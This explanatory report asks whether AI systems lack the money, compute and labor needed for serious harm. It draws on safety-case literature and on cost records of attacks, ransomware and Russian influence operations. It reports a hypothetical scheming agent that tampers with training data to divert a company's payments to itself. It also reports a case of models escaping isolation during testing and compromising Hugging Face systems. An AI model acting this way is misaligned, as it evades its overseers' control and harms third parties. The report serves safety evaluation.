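# How much money, compute and human labor serious harms would require

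## What is claimed when someone says an AI lacks the resources to do serious harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and the companies that build them have to judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe. A person might misuse the system, or the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. One reason for reassurance is that a computer program owns no money, runs on processors that belong to somebody else, and employs nobody. If serious harm requires a large budget or a large staff, a system with neither cannot do it.

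How much this claim should reassure us depends on the resources serious harm requires. Records show how much money and how many people some past influence campaigns, cyberattacks, frauds and physical attacks used. The claim has to be more precise before anyone can check it against those records.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

The claim that an AI lacks the resources to do serious harm is usually a premise in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The developer sets an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of a disaster below some figure, and argues that the system meets it, using test results and expert opinion as evidence. The developer must also state the scope of the argument, for instance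 who may use the system and under what safeguards. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Critics in those industries say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. AI adds another difficulty, since developers find out what a large model can do only after training it, whereas engineers specify an aircraft before they build it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). A claim that a model cannot do something therefore rests on tests, and it may need revising whenever someone modifies the model or finds a better way to use it.

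Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use a robber and a diamond to explain the available arguments that an AI is safe. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm says it is safe (deference). Someone who makes an inability argument claims that the AI, like the infant, could not do the harm even if it tried. The standard form of this argument has six premises.

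1. A red team, meaning a group whose job is to think like an attacker, has listed strategies by which the system or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which the system would have to manage if it were able to carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks.
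4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system would be.

Clymer and colleagues admit that the last premise is hard to defend because no red team thinks of everything. They suggest leaving a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

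One of their examples bears directly on resources. The unacceptable outcome is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own. The strategy is to survive and replicate on the internet at a profit until they have "accumulated significant financial resources". The proxy task is to set up, unaided, an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. In this example the AI needs money to gain destructive power, and the task tests whether it could begin to earn that money. The example gives no figure for "significant". Opening the account would be a good part of the difficulty if $10,000 were enough, but if the AI needed $10 billion, it would be a trivial first step and a reviewer would learn very little from a pass.

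Clymer and colleagues hold that an inability argument should work even for a system on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. A resource claim, meaning an inability argument that rests on the system's lack of money, computing power or human labor, conflicts with this standard because it assumes the system lacks such resources. An AI that is harmless only because it lacks resources looks more like the robber in jail than like the infant, since someone has to keep it from getting them.

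### Harm inability, and means that nobody granted

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the same ideas to scheming, by which they mean an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They split the risk into three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

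Harm inability is the argument that the last factor is low because the system is not capable enough, even if nobody tries to stop it. The argument can be absolute or limited to a single setting. For instance, a model with superhuman persuasion skills could not use them if its only job were to sort items into categories and it had nowhere to write out its reasoning.

A resource claim is one way to argue that the last factor is low. If the claim holds, nobody has to settle whether the system is scheming. This is especially useful if Balesni and colleagues are right that no safety case can yet rest mainly on evidence that a system's goals are good.

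They support harm inability with tests of capability, and mention only in a footnote that one could instead argue from what a system lacks. That can work for a simple system. Anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early language model, was built can conclude that it cannot process sound. They warn against arguing this way about a highly autonomous system, because it could gain affordances that the people deploying it never meant it to have. An affordance is a means of acting that the surroundings offer, such as an internet connection, a password or a bank account.

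Balesni and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent with no money prepares training data inside an AI company, without unrestricted internet access. It tampers with the data so that a partner company's payments would later go to an account the agent controls. It succeeds in about half of the tests, and Balesni and colleagues conclude that the developer cannot claim harm inability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a comparable later case, a real one, in which models gained access rather than money. During internal security tests with reduced safeguards, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

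It is also getting harder to argue that AIs lack the skill to do serious harm. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model has to argue that it is controlled, that it is trustworthy, or that it lacks something other than skill. Safety arguments therefore depend more on the claim about resources than they did when models were weak.

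### The claim as an inequality

Put exactly, the resource claim is that for every serious harm, what the system can obtain is less than what the harm requires. Let *B* be the resources the system can obtain, *H* the set of serious harms, and *C(h)* the least that harm *h* requires. Then the claim is:

*B* < *C(h)* for every *h* in *H*

The word "every" makes this a demanding statement, because one affordable serious harm is enough to make it false. If a system can get $100,000, a catastrophe that costs $50,000 refutes the claim, even if ninety-nine other kinds cost $10 million each. Similarly, the cheapest way of causing a given harm is the one that matters. If one group spent $5 million on an attack and another got the same result for $200,000, the relevant figure is $200,000. "Requires" is imprecise, because spending more usually raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. *C(h)*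 is best read as the spending that gives a competent attacker a real chance of success.

The left-hand side depends on what a system can obtain, and what it holds on its first day is a poor guide to what it could earn, steal or talk people into giving it. Developers do watch for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company treats as dangerous, lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a research area and defines it partly as the ability to acquire resources to maintain and scale the system's own operations. But *B* changes with every new model, so estimates of it are soon out of date. Anyone can examine the history of the right-hand side. If some serious harm turns out to require very few resources, the exact value of *B* hardly matters.

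If an AI system had the resources that a harm requires, there would be one less reason to think it safe. It might still be unable to do the harm, since a well-funded attacker may lack access to the target or the skill to exploit it.

### How bad is "serious"?

The set *H* depends on where one draws the line, and published lines differ a great deal. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), enacted in September 2025 as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A committee analysis for the California Assembly adds that the damage must be to property, or a loss of property, and must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. Legislators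 chose the threshold of 50 people and changed it while the bill was under discussion; an earlier draft, which the California Assembly also analyzed, set it at 100.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also cover lesser harms. Yet its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses figures close to California's. OpenAI acknowledges there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

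| Source | People | Money | Limited to a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| Clymer and colleagues, as an example | Thousands killed | Billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
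| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| Buhl and colleagues, as an example | Tens of thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage | Not stated |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, then the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are at least 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for damage than those in California's SB 53. An attack that destroyed $10 billion of property would be far above SB 53's damage threshold but far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s. The wording of the thresholds also matters. A fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a million people causes $2 billion in losses, but it is doubtful whether a million separate thefts count as a single incident.

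Lowering the threshold for serious harm adds harms to *H* and removes none, so the minimum resources needed to cause one can only fall or stay the same. A resource claim might therefore hold at OpenAI's threshold and fail at California's, and no one can check a claim that names no threshold.

OpenAI also considers cost when deciding which capabilities its framework should track most closely. Among other requirements, the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with the tools of about 2021. A known harm can therefore count as new because AI has made it cheaper to cause. This wording may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the highest thresholds in it. The Next Web's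 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company planned to involve outside organizations.

### Money, compute and labor

Money here means whatever an attacker can spend, in any currency a seller will accept. Labor is the working time of employees, freelancers, volunteers or people tricked into helping. Compute is computing power, measured in processors, hours of processor time or tokens.

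AI use is measured and priced in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens, and the model's reply counts too. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task, excluding the cost of training it. In the simplest case, it is the number of tokens per attempt times the price per token, divided by the success rate if the model often fails and has to start again. In a hypothetical example, a job uses two million tokens per attempt at $10 per million, and one attempt in four succeeds. Each attempt costs $20, so a finished job costs $80 on average. A person who needed 20 hours at $30 an hour would cost $600.

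Most users of the leading models send their text to the developer's servers and pay by the token, so the developer can monitor their use and close their accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, and run the model on their own machines. They still have to pay for processors and electricity, but not for training, and the developer cannot cut them off. A misaligned AI that had copied its own weights to outside servers would be in much the same position.

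Money, compute and labor can each be converted into the others. Money hires people and rents processors. Compute becomes labor when a model does work a person would otherwise do, and many copies of a model running in parallel can replace a staff. Labor earns money, legally or illegally. In the Mechanical Turk example, compute is used to do paid work, and the pay buys more compute. If every dollar spent on compute brings in *r* dollars, a starting sum *B* grows to *B* × *r*ⁿ after *n* rounds of reinvestment. If *r* is 1.1, the sum doubles in a little over seven rounds, as long as there is enough paid work. If *r* is below 1, the sum shrinks toward zero. A lack of money is therefore temporary for a system that can earn more than its inference costs.

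Money, compute and human labor are not always easy to exchange for one another. A model cannot carry a parcel, so an operation that requires someone at a particular place needs a person, who may refuse or go to the police. Renting a large number of processors usually means passing a provider's identity checks. A single dollar total is an adequate estimate of the resources needed for work done entirely on a screen. If an operation needs people on the ground or a willing seller, the estimate needs to list headcount and purchases separately, because money alone may not secure them.

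## How is the cost of a harmful operation worked out?

Attackers do not publish what they spend, so estimates come from court filings, leaked internal records, market price lists and reconstructions by investigators. Each kind of evidence tends to have its own kind of error.

### Four kinds of evidence

Prosecutors write court filings to prove charges against particular people. They include the payments and jobs that support those charges and have little reason to add up the rest, so a budget taken from an indictment is usually too low. Filings also leave out attackers whom nobody identified. They are more useful for learning how a group was staffed. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) examines who did what in Conti, a group that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms. It draws partly on indictments of the makers of Trickbot, a malicious program closely tied to Conti.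 Those indictments describe separate jobs for managers, developers and the people who sent the program out.

Leaked records give a much better view of the payroll, but they cover only the leaked channel. Conti's staff asked for wages and expenses in chats that became public in 2022, while the group dealt with its victims mainly through a separate portal. The chats alone show $31.2 million of spending and $3.4 million of ransoms, which would suggest that Conti was losing money. Gray and colleagues raised the estimate of income to $77.9 million by tracing payments through Bitcoin's public ledger and adding ransoms already on record. They think even this is probably too low, because Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found $180 million for 2021 alone.

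Leaked documents are also a poor guide to results. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) examines more than 3,000 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that took part in a campaign of fake news sites. It concludes that observers overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency even used its opponents' countermeasures to strengthen its position. Contractors have a motive to tell clients that the work is succeeding, so their invoices are probably more reliable than their progress reports.

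Price lists show what sellers ask or buyers offer, which may be far from what anyone pays. Zerodium, a company that bought software flaws, advertised up to $2.5 million for a complete and lasting way into Android phones. Mark Dowd, who has long worked in this trade for government customers, explains in the podcast interview *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024) that this figure describes a best case that almost nothing on offer would meet. At the cheap end of the market, asking prices understate the real cost because many of the goods do not work. *Dark deals*, a study of underground sales of exploits (programs that use software flaws), counted about 23 offers a month, and *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits* adds that sellers often supply incomplete or faked proof. If one purchase in four works, a buyer who pays $500 each time spends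 an average of $2,000 per working exploit. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) describes cheating in such markets as a tax on every transaction, which criminals avoid by forming gangs with people they trust.

Leaks can sometimes be used to check the lists. Tsyrklevich (2015) examined leaked emails from Hacking Team, a spyware seller in Milan, and found that for two early purchases the company paid about half the price up front. It paid the rest over the next two months, as long as the flaw remained unfixed. If the flaw was fixed early, the buyer could therefore end up paying only about half the agreed price.

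Investigators reconstruct an operation's cost from bank records, receipts and interviews. This is usually the most complete evidence, but it tends to miss anything that left no record, and estimates for the same operation can differ widely. The Commonwealth's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* repeats a US estimate of about $200,000 for the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* puts the cost at $400,000 to $500,000. An FBI official had also told a Senate committee that the hijackers used another $200,000 to $300,000 in cash, but the Commission's staff found no financial analysis behind this and treated it as a mistake. The staff also could not trace all the money, because the hijackers sometimes withdrew large sums and then deposited large sums, and nobody could tell whether the deposits were new money.

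### One attack, or the organization behind it

The same investigators left al Qaeda's training camps out of the total because the camps "existed independently of the plot". They accepted that the total should include the extra cost of training these particular men, but thought any figure would be little more than a guess. They tried to estimate the marginal cost, which is the additional money an existing organization spends to mount one more attack. The average cost, which is the organization's whole budget divided by the number of attacks it mounts, can be several times higher.

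The Express Tribune's *The business of terror* (2017) reports figures from a Pakistani government assessment that show the gap between the marginal and average cost of an operation. Militant groups typically had budgets of 5 million to 25 million rupees a year, and each operation cost 0.5 million to 2.5 million. If a group at the bottom of both ranges mounted two operations a year, the marginal cost of each would be 0.5 million rupees, and the average cost, its annual budget divided by two, would be 2.5 million. The Council of Europe's *Financing of terrorism* lists some of the other expenses such groups have, including upkeep, technical necessities and the spread of ideology.

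Which figure to use depends on the attacker. The marginal cost is right for an established group deciding whether to strike again. A newcomer, such as an AI system with no organization behind it, would also have to pay for whatever parts of the organization the attack needs, which might include training but probably not propaganda. Technical work raises a similar question, since a flaw that took months to find may take an afternoon to use again. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, sets out how smartcard evaluators score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it.

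Cash totals also leave out resources the attackers didn't have to buy or raise money for. The 9/11 Commission found that the plotters in Hamburg seem to have supported themselves until late 1999. One drew a salary from the military of the United Arab Emirates, another worked occasional jobs and a third lived on money from his parents. The ransomware group Conti began with funds left over from Ryuk, an earlier ransomware operation. Other attackers use stolen passwords, hijacked computers or unpaid work by people who believe in their cause. An estimate should give the cash spent and list these inputs with their replacement cost, meaning what a different attacker would have to pay for them. Some inputs have no replacement cost because nobody sells them. For example, a disloyal employee inside the target is better recorded as access than as money.

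### Why famous successes mislead

Even a perfectly accurate figure for one attack can be very misleading about how much damage a given sum will cause. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts at $50,000 each. Ninety-seven cause no damage, two cause $1 million each, and one causes $500 million. The cost-to-damage ratio (damage divided by the attacker's spending) depends almost entirely on which attempts one counts.

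| Attempts counted | Spent | Damage | Damage per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous one only | $50,000 | $500 million | 10,000 to 1 |
| All 100 | $5 million | $502 million | About 100 to 1 |
| All except the famous one | $4.95 million | $2 million | About 0.4 to 1 |

Journalists and officials nearly always quote the first kind of ratio. For instance, the Commonwealth puts the cost of the 1993 Bishopsgate bomb in London at £3,000 and the damage at over £1 billion, a ratio of more than 300,000 to 1 that excludes the bombs that failed.

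What an attacker could expect before starting is the expected damage per dollar. To find it, multiply each possible amount of damage by its probability, add the results and divide by the cost of an attempt:

(0.01 × $500 million + 0.02 × $1 million) ÷ $50,000 ≈ 100

Working out the cost of a harmful operation requires a count of failed attempts, which is hard to get. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a database of 28,445 terrorist attacks, of which only 10,878 injured or killed anyone. The database may not include plots that people abandoned or the police stopped early. Records of cyber incidents usually don't include the damage. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, had records of 132,126 events but a loss figure for only 3.5% of them, and companies often keep quiet to protect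 their reputations.

A short run of attempts can mislead in the opposite direction. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% per attempt, 100 attempts still have a 37% chance of producing none. Someone who saw only that run would probably calculate a ratio below 1 and conclude that attackers were wasting their money.

### Heavy-tailed losses

The invented example has one loss 500 times larger than the next. Real losses are similarly uneven. Statisticians call them heavy-tailed, which means that events far above the average are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Human height follows a bell curve. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if height were heavy-tailed with about the same average, some 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

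Shevchenko and colleagues found that 85% of the 4,667 cyber events with a known loss cost less than $2 million, 1.4% cost more than $100 million and 0.17%, about eight events, cost more than $1 billion. Many of the 4,667 events were accidents or privacy violations rather than attacks, but malicious data breaches show the same pattern. The median breach cost $0.5 million, but a few enormous losses raised the mean to $22 million.

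Deaths from terrorism are similar. The 9,101 fatal attacks in the data of Clauset and colleagues killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on September 11, killed 2,749. That one attack accounts for about 7% of all the deaths. Above roughly a dozen deaths, the figures follow a power law, in which the probability of an attack killing at least *x* people is proportional to

*x*⁻ᵃ, with *a* ≈ 1.4

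An attack at least ten times as deadly is then about 24 times as rare. If the deadliness of attacks followed a bell curve, such an attack would be so rare that nobody would expect to see one.

If *a* falls below 1, even the average stops being useful. Losses ten times as large are then less than ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the total than the step below it, and the average keeps rising as new record losses occur. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that cyber losses largely follow this pattern in every business sector and risk category. The pattern must stop at some size because actual losses are finite. Still, an average from ten years of data may poorly predict the next ten, and damage per dollar would have no stable value even if every attacker's budget were public.

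Clauset and colleagues argue that the largest attacks follow the same statistical pattern as the small ones and need no separate explanation, although they allow that the operations themselves may differ. But their data contain no budgets, and two situations could produce the same pattern. Attackers might all be much alike, with chance deciding which attack becomes a disaster, in which case more money mainly buys more attempts. Or a few attackers with unusual skill, access or funding might cause most of the disasters, and one of them could succeed at the first try.

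### What a small budget buys

Suppose each $50,000 attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing the $500 million disaster. A 50% chance of at least one disaster would take 69 attempts and cost $3.45 million. A 90% chance would take 230 attempts and cost $11.5 million. So a single $50,000 attempt could cause the disaster, but nobody could rely on causing it for that amount. These estimates are too favorable to the attacker, because they assume that the police make no arrests after the early failures and that defenders learn nothing from them.

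The 1% figure is uncertain because one disaster in 100 attempts is statistically compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4% per attempt. The cost of a 50% chance of at least one disaster could therefore be anywhere from $650,000 to more than $100 million. An estimate based on a single famous case, with no count of the failures, would be even less certain.

The budget of a famous success therefore often underestimates what an attacker would need to spend to have a real chance. This gives the resource claim some support, but a developer cannot rely on it much, because a system that spent $50,000 on one attempt with a 1% chance of success would already exceed a safety case's limit of one in a thousand. The number of attackers also matters. If 69 people, or 69 copies of an AI system, each made one such attempt, the chance of a disaster would be about even, the same as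 if one person tried 69 times, though none of them could count on succeeding.

### What to record for each case

Because money predicts damage poorly, comparing cases fairly requires more than knowing the budget and the loss in each. Engineers who certify secure hardware have a similar problem. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates an attack by elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity. In one general scale that GlobalPlatform reproduces, scores for time range from 1 point for under a week to 19 for over six months, and scores for expertise range from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team with several kinds of expert.

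When judging a resource claim, it is better to keep eight separate entries than to combine them into a points total. A total is convenient when a product has to pass or fail, but here it would hide the most useful information, which is what shortage would have stopped the attacker.

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Money | Cash spent on the attack, in the prices of the time; the organization's budget, separately; inputs that were free |
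| People | How many took part, and on what terms |
| Time | From the first preparations to the damage |
| Compute | The amount used, where anyone recorded it |
| Access | Systems, materials, places or insiders the attacker had to reach, and whether money could have bought them |
| Skill | Whether the work needed rare expertise or ordinary competence |
| Damage | Deaths, injuries and financial losses, with direct losses kept apart from knock-on effects |
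| Confidence | How good the evidence is for the other entries |

Skill is probably the hardest of these to estimate. Rosso, Allodi and colleagues (2024) found that some cyberattacks on computer-controlled machinery, such as Stuxnet, had required expert knowledge of the equipment, while anyone with ordinary IT knowledge could have carried out others. They knew of no way to measure this difference and proposed counting the required knowledge as a separate requirement from money.

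Confidence can be high when two independent kinds of evidence roughly agree, moderate when there is one detailed source, such as a leaked payroll or an official reconstruction, and low when there is only a number that somebody repeated without explaining it. A low-confidence figure can still be useful. The £3,000 figure for the Bishopsgate bomb is given without any calculation, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only £30,000.

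## What have influence operations cost, and what did the money buy?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Most of the work is writing posts, making pictures and running social media accounts, so it needs little equipment. The costs are unusually well documented because investigators have obtained internal records from two Russian organizations. The damage is much harder to establish, since a false post destroys no property and readers may ignore it.

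### Project Lakhta

Project Lakhta was a Russian program that ran fake social media accounts and news sites from at least 2014. Its best-known part was the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that journalists called the troll factory. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large government catering contracts, paid for the program through his company Concord.

*Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), written for a US court by an FBI agent, sets out the program's finances. It draws on the records of the program's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, who sent Concord a budget about once a month. Actual spending was about 720 million rubles in 2016 and 733 million in 2017. Holt uses a flat rate of 60 rubles to the dollar, which gives $12 million and $12.2 million. The average rate in 2016 was closer to 67, which would make that year's total about $10.7 million. The money paid for work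 aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States.

Khusyaynova's proposed budgets for January 2016 to June 2018 total more than $35 million, but this larger figure is planned spending. For four months of 2018, Holt gives both the budget Khusyaynova proposed and the money she then asked Concord to release. Her requests total 302 million rubles, about 70% of the 432 million proposed. The true share may be higher, because Holt may not have listed every request.

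Very little of the money went on advertising. In the first half of 2018 the proposed budget was more than $10 million, and Khusyaynova recorded the following spending on social media:

| Item, January to June 2018 | Rubles | Share of the proposed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements | 3.7 million (about $60,000) | 0.6% |
| Instagram advertisements | 385,000 (about $6,000) | 0.06% |
| "Bloggers" and developing accounts on Twitter | 1.1 million (about $18,000) | 0.2% |

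Even if Concord released only 70% of the proposed budget, the three items would make up just over 1% of the money released. An estimate of the operation's cost based on its advertising bill would therefore be about a hundred times too low.

Holt lists the other expenses, including salaries, office rent, travel, software and garbage disposal, but does not break down the total. Salaries were probably the largest item. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Prigozhin, the agency and others describes hundreds of employees, with separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, computing and finance. If there were 400 employees, $12 million a year would be $30,000 per employee, including desks and equipment.

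By July 2016, more than 80 employees worked in the department aimed at Americans. If the agency employed 400 people and every department cost the same per head, the American department cost about $2.4 million a year. If the agency employed 800, the department cost about $1.2 million on the same assumption. The part of Project Lakhta that tried to influence the 2016 US election may therefore have cost only a few million dollars.

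The operation took time and labor as well as money. The agency set up its American department by April 2014, two and a half years before the election. Two employees lied on their visa applications and spent three weeks traveling through nine states to gather information. The "specialists" who ran the fake accounts worked day and night shifts to match American time zones. Americans also promoted and attended rallies for little or no pay, without knowing who was behind them. A newcomer with $12 million could hire the staff quickly, but would still need time to build accounts that people followed.

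### The Social Design Agency

Prigozhin's troll factory closed after he died in August 2023, and The Insider reports that the Social Design Agency then became the Kremlin's main contractor for fake content. Its websites imitating real newspapers are known as the "Doppelganger" campaign. According to Shekhovtsov's *The Kremlin's New Contractors*, Prigozhin ran his troll factory fairly independently, whereas officials in Russia's Presidential Administration help plan and manage the Social Design Agency's work. The state therefore pays for some of the labor, which the company's own budget would not include.

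*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) uses 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's tool for managing ad campaigns to calculate what the company paid Facebook. Between May and July 2022, the company spent about $48,000 on the advertisements in these screenshots. They appeared at least 15.2 million times and brought 74,000 clicks to propaganda sites, at about 65 cents per click.

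They knew the audience for later advertisements but not the price, so they assumed prices had stayed the same. This gave a total of about $455,000 for 2022 to 2024. They consider the figure incomplete because it covers only the advertisements they and others detected, mainly in France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

The company worked fast. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 cartoons by its staff to 360 advertisements, and 68% of the cartoons appeared in an advertisement within a week of being drawn. Two days after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, approved advertisements accusing Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. The advertisements reached more than 237,000 accounts.

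Limited access to the platform sometimes held the company back, and a bigger budget would not have solved this problem. In notes from June 2024, staff complained that political advertising had become impossible in Germany, although there were still "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland.

The company's claimed output is much more impressive than its advertising bill. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a report in which the company claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, along with 39,899 other pieces of content, including 4,641 videos. The records list eight "commentators" and one "bot farm operator". Eight people would each have had to write 35,000 comments a day, so if the comments existed, software must have posted nearly all of them.

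It is uncertain how many people work for the company. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions on 49 of them in May 2026, including writers, translators and video makers, so 49 is probably a minimum.

The company also judged its success by results it may not have caused. Its targets included 20% in the polls for Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, and the same for the National Rally in France, but both parties could have gained support for many other reasons. After far-right parties did well in the 2024 European elections, the company recorded "a serious success of the campaign in social networks", though it conceded in the same document that such parties do not always side with Russia.

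Its staff also collected foreign press coverage of Doppelganger for their reports, and used Meta's counts of misinformation and the work of fact-checkers as evidence of their impact. This helps explain Pamment and Tsurtsumia's conclusion that exposure could strengthen the company's position. However, Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* reports that the planners were disappointed with Latvia.

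### Buying the service, or only the accounts

Someone without the staff to run an influence operation can hire a team to do it. In 2023 a group of news organizations led by Forbidden Stories exposed "Team Jorge", an Israeli team run by Tal Hanan, after three reporters posed as clients. Hanan asked for between €6 million and €15 million to interfere in an election. He showed the reporters software that controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles, and said his team had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. He has denied any wrongdoing.

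Both the prices and the record come from the man selling the service. Leaked emails show that he asked for far less in 2015, when he offered the consultancy Cambridge Analytica an eight-week campaign in Latin America for $160,000. In 2017 he asked for $400,000 to $600,000 a month for work in Kenya. Cambridge Analytica turned him down, saying its clients would not pay that much.

Fake accounts are only a small part of such a price. To open an account, a user usually has to enter a code that the platform sends to a phone number, and sellers with racks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives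 averages for the year to July 2025:

| By country | Price per account | By platform | Price per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | Facebook's owner, Meta | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |

As in other underground markets, some of the goods are faulty. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average American price of $0.26, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and $0.29 or less from the second. At those prices, verifying Hanan's 30,000 profiles would cost $37,000 at most, or less than $200,000 if each profile needed accounts on five platforms. His clients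 would have been paying mainly for things like staff, hacking and his profit.

Account prices respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so an operator needs numbers from the target country. An operator can use a Facebook account registered anywhere to discuss another country's election. Even on WhatsApp, a 15% rise would add only 15 cents to the price of a one-dollar account, which would not stop anyone from buying it.

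Fake engagement is even cheaper. According to a 2022 study that the university cites, €10 bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. At that rate, the Social Design Agency's 33.9 million comments would have cost about $1.7 million. The agency also claimed 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai. That many fake views would cost less than $10,000, so a view count is poor evidence that people saw a story, let alone believed it.

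### Paying parties and voters

Russia has also spent much larger sums on politics in neighboring countries. Documents seen by The Insider show more than $10 million of Russian state money going to promote the Alliance of Patriots of Georgia, which never won more than about 5% of the vote. One of the men who arranged the funding deliberately picked candidates in the region who had little chance of winning, which suggests that the people spending the money cared more about the budget than the result.

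Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people, has probably been the target of the most intensive spending. In October 2024, Moldovan police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman, had sent about $39 million from Russia to some 138,000 Moldovans in two months, or roughly $280 each. Moldovans were about to elect a president and vote on whether to add the goal of joining the European Union to the constitution. The pro-European side won the referendum by less than one percentage point, and the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, won re-election.

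Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, Sandu accused Russia of spending hundreds of millions of euros to buy votes. Her party kept its majority. The only figures from the Russian side are lower. Veridica's *The shadow factory of influence*, an opinion piece based on leaked documents, estimates the annual budget at 5 billion to 8 billion rubles, or at least $50 million to $80 million, and describes much of it as lost to corruption and inefficiency. None of these totals is well established. Sandu and the police had political reasons to give a high number, and the money in the leaked budgets may never have reached Moldova.

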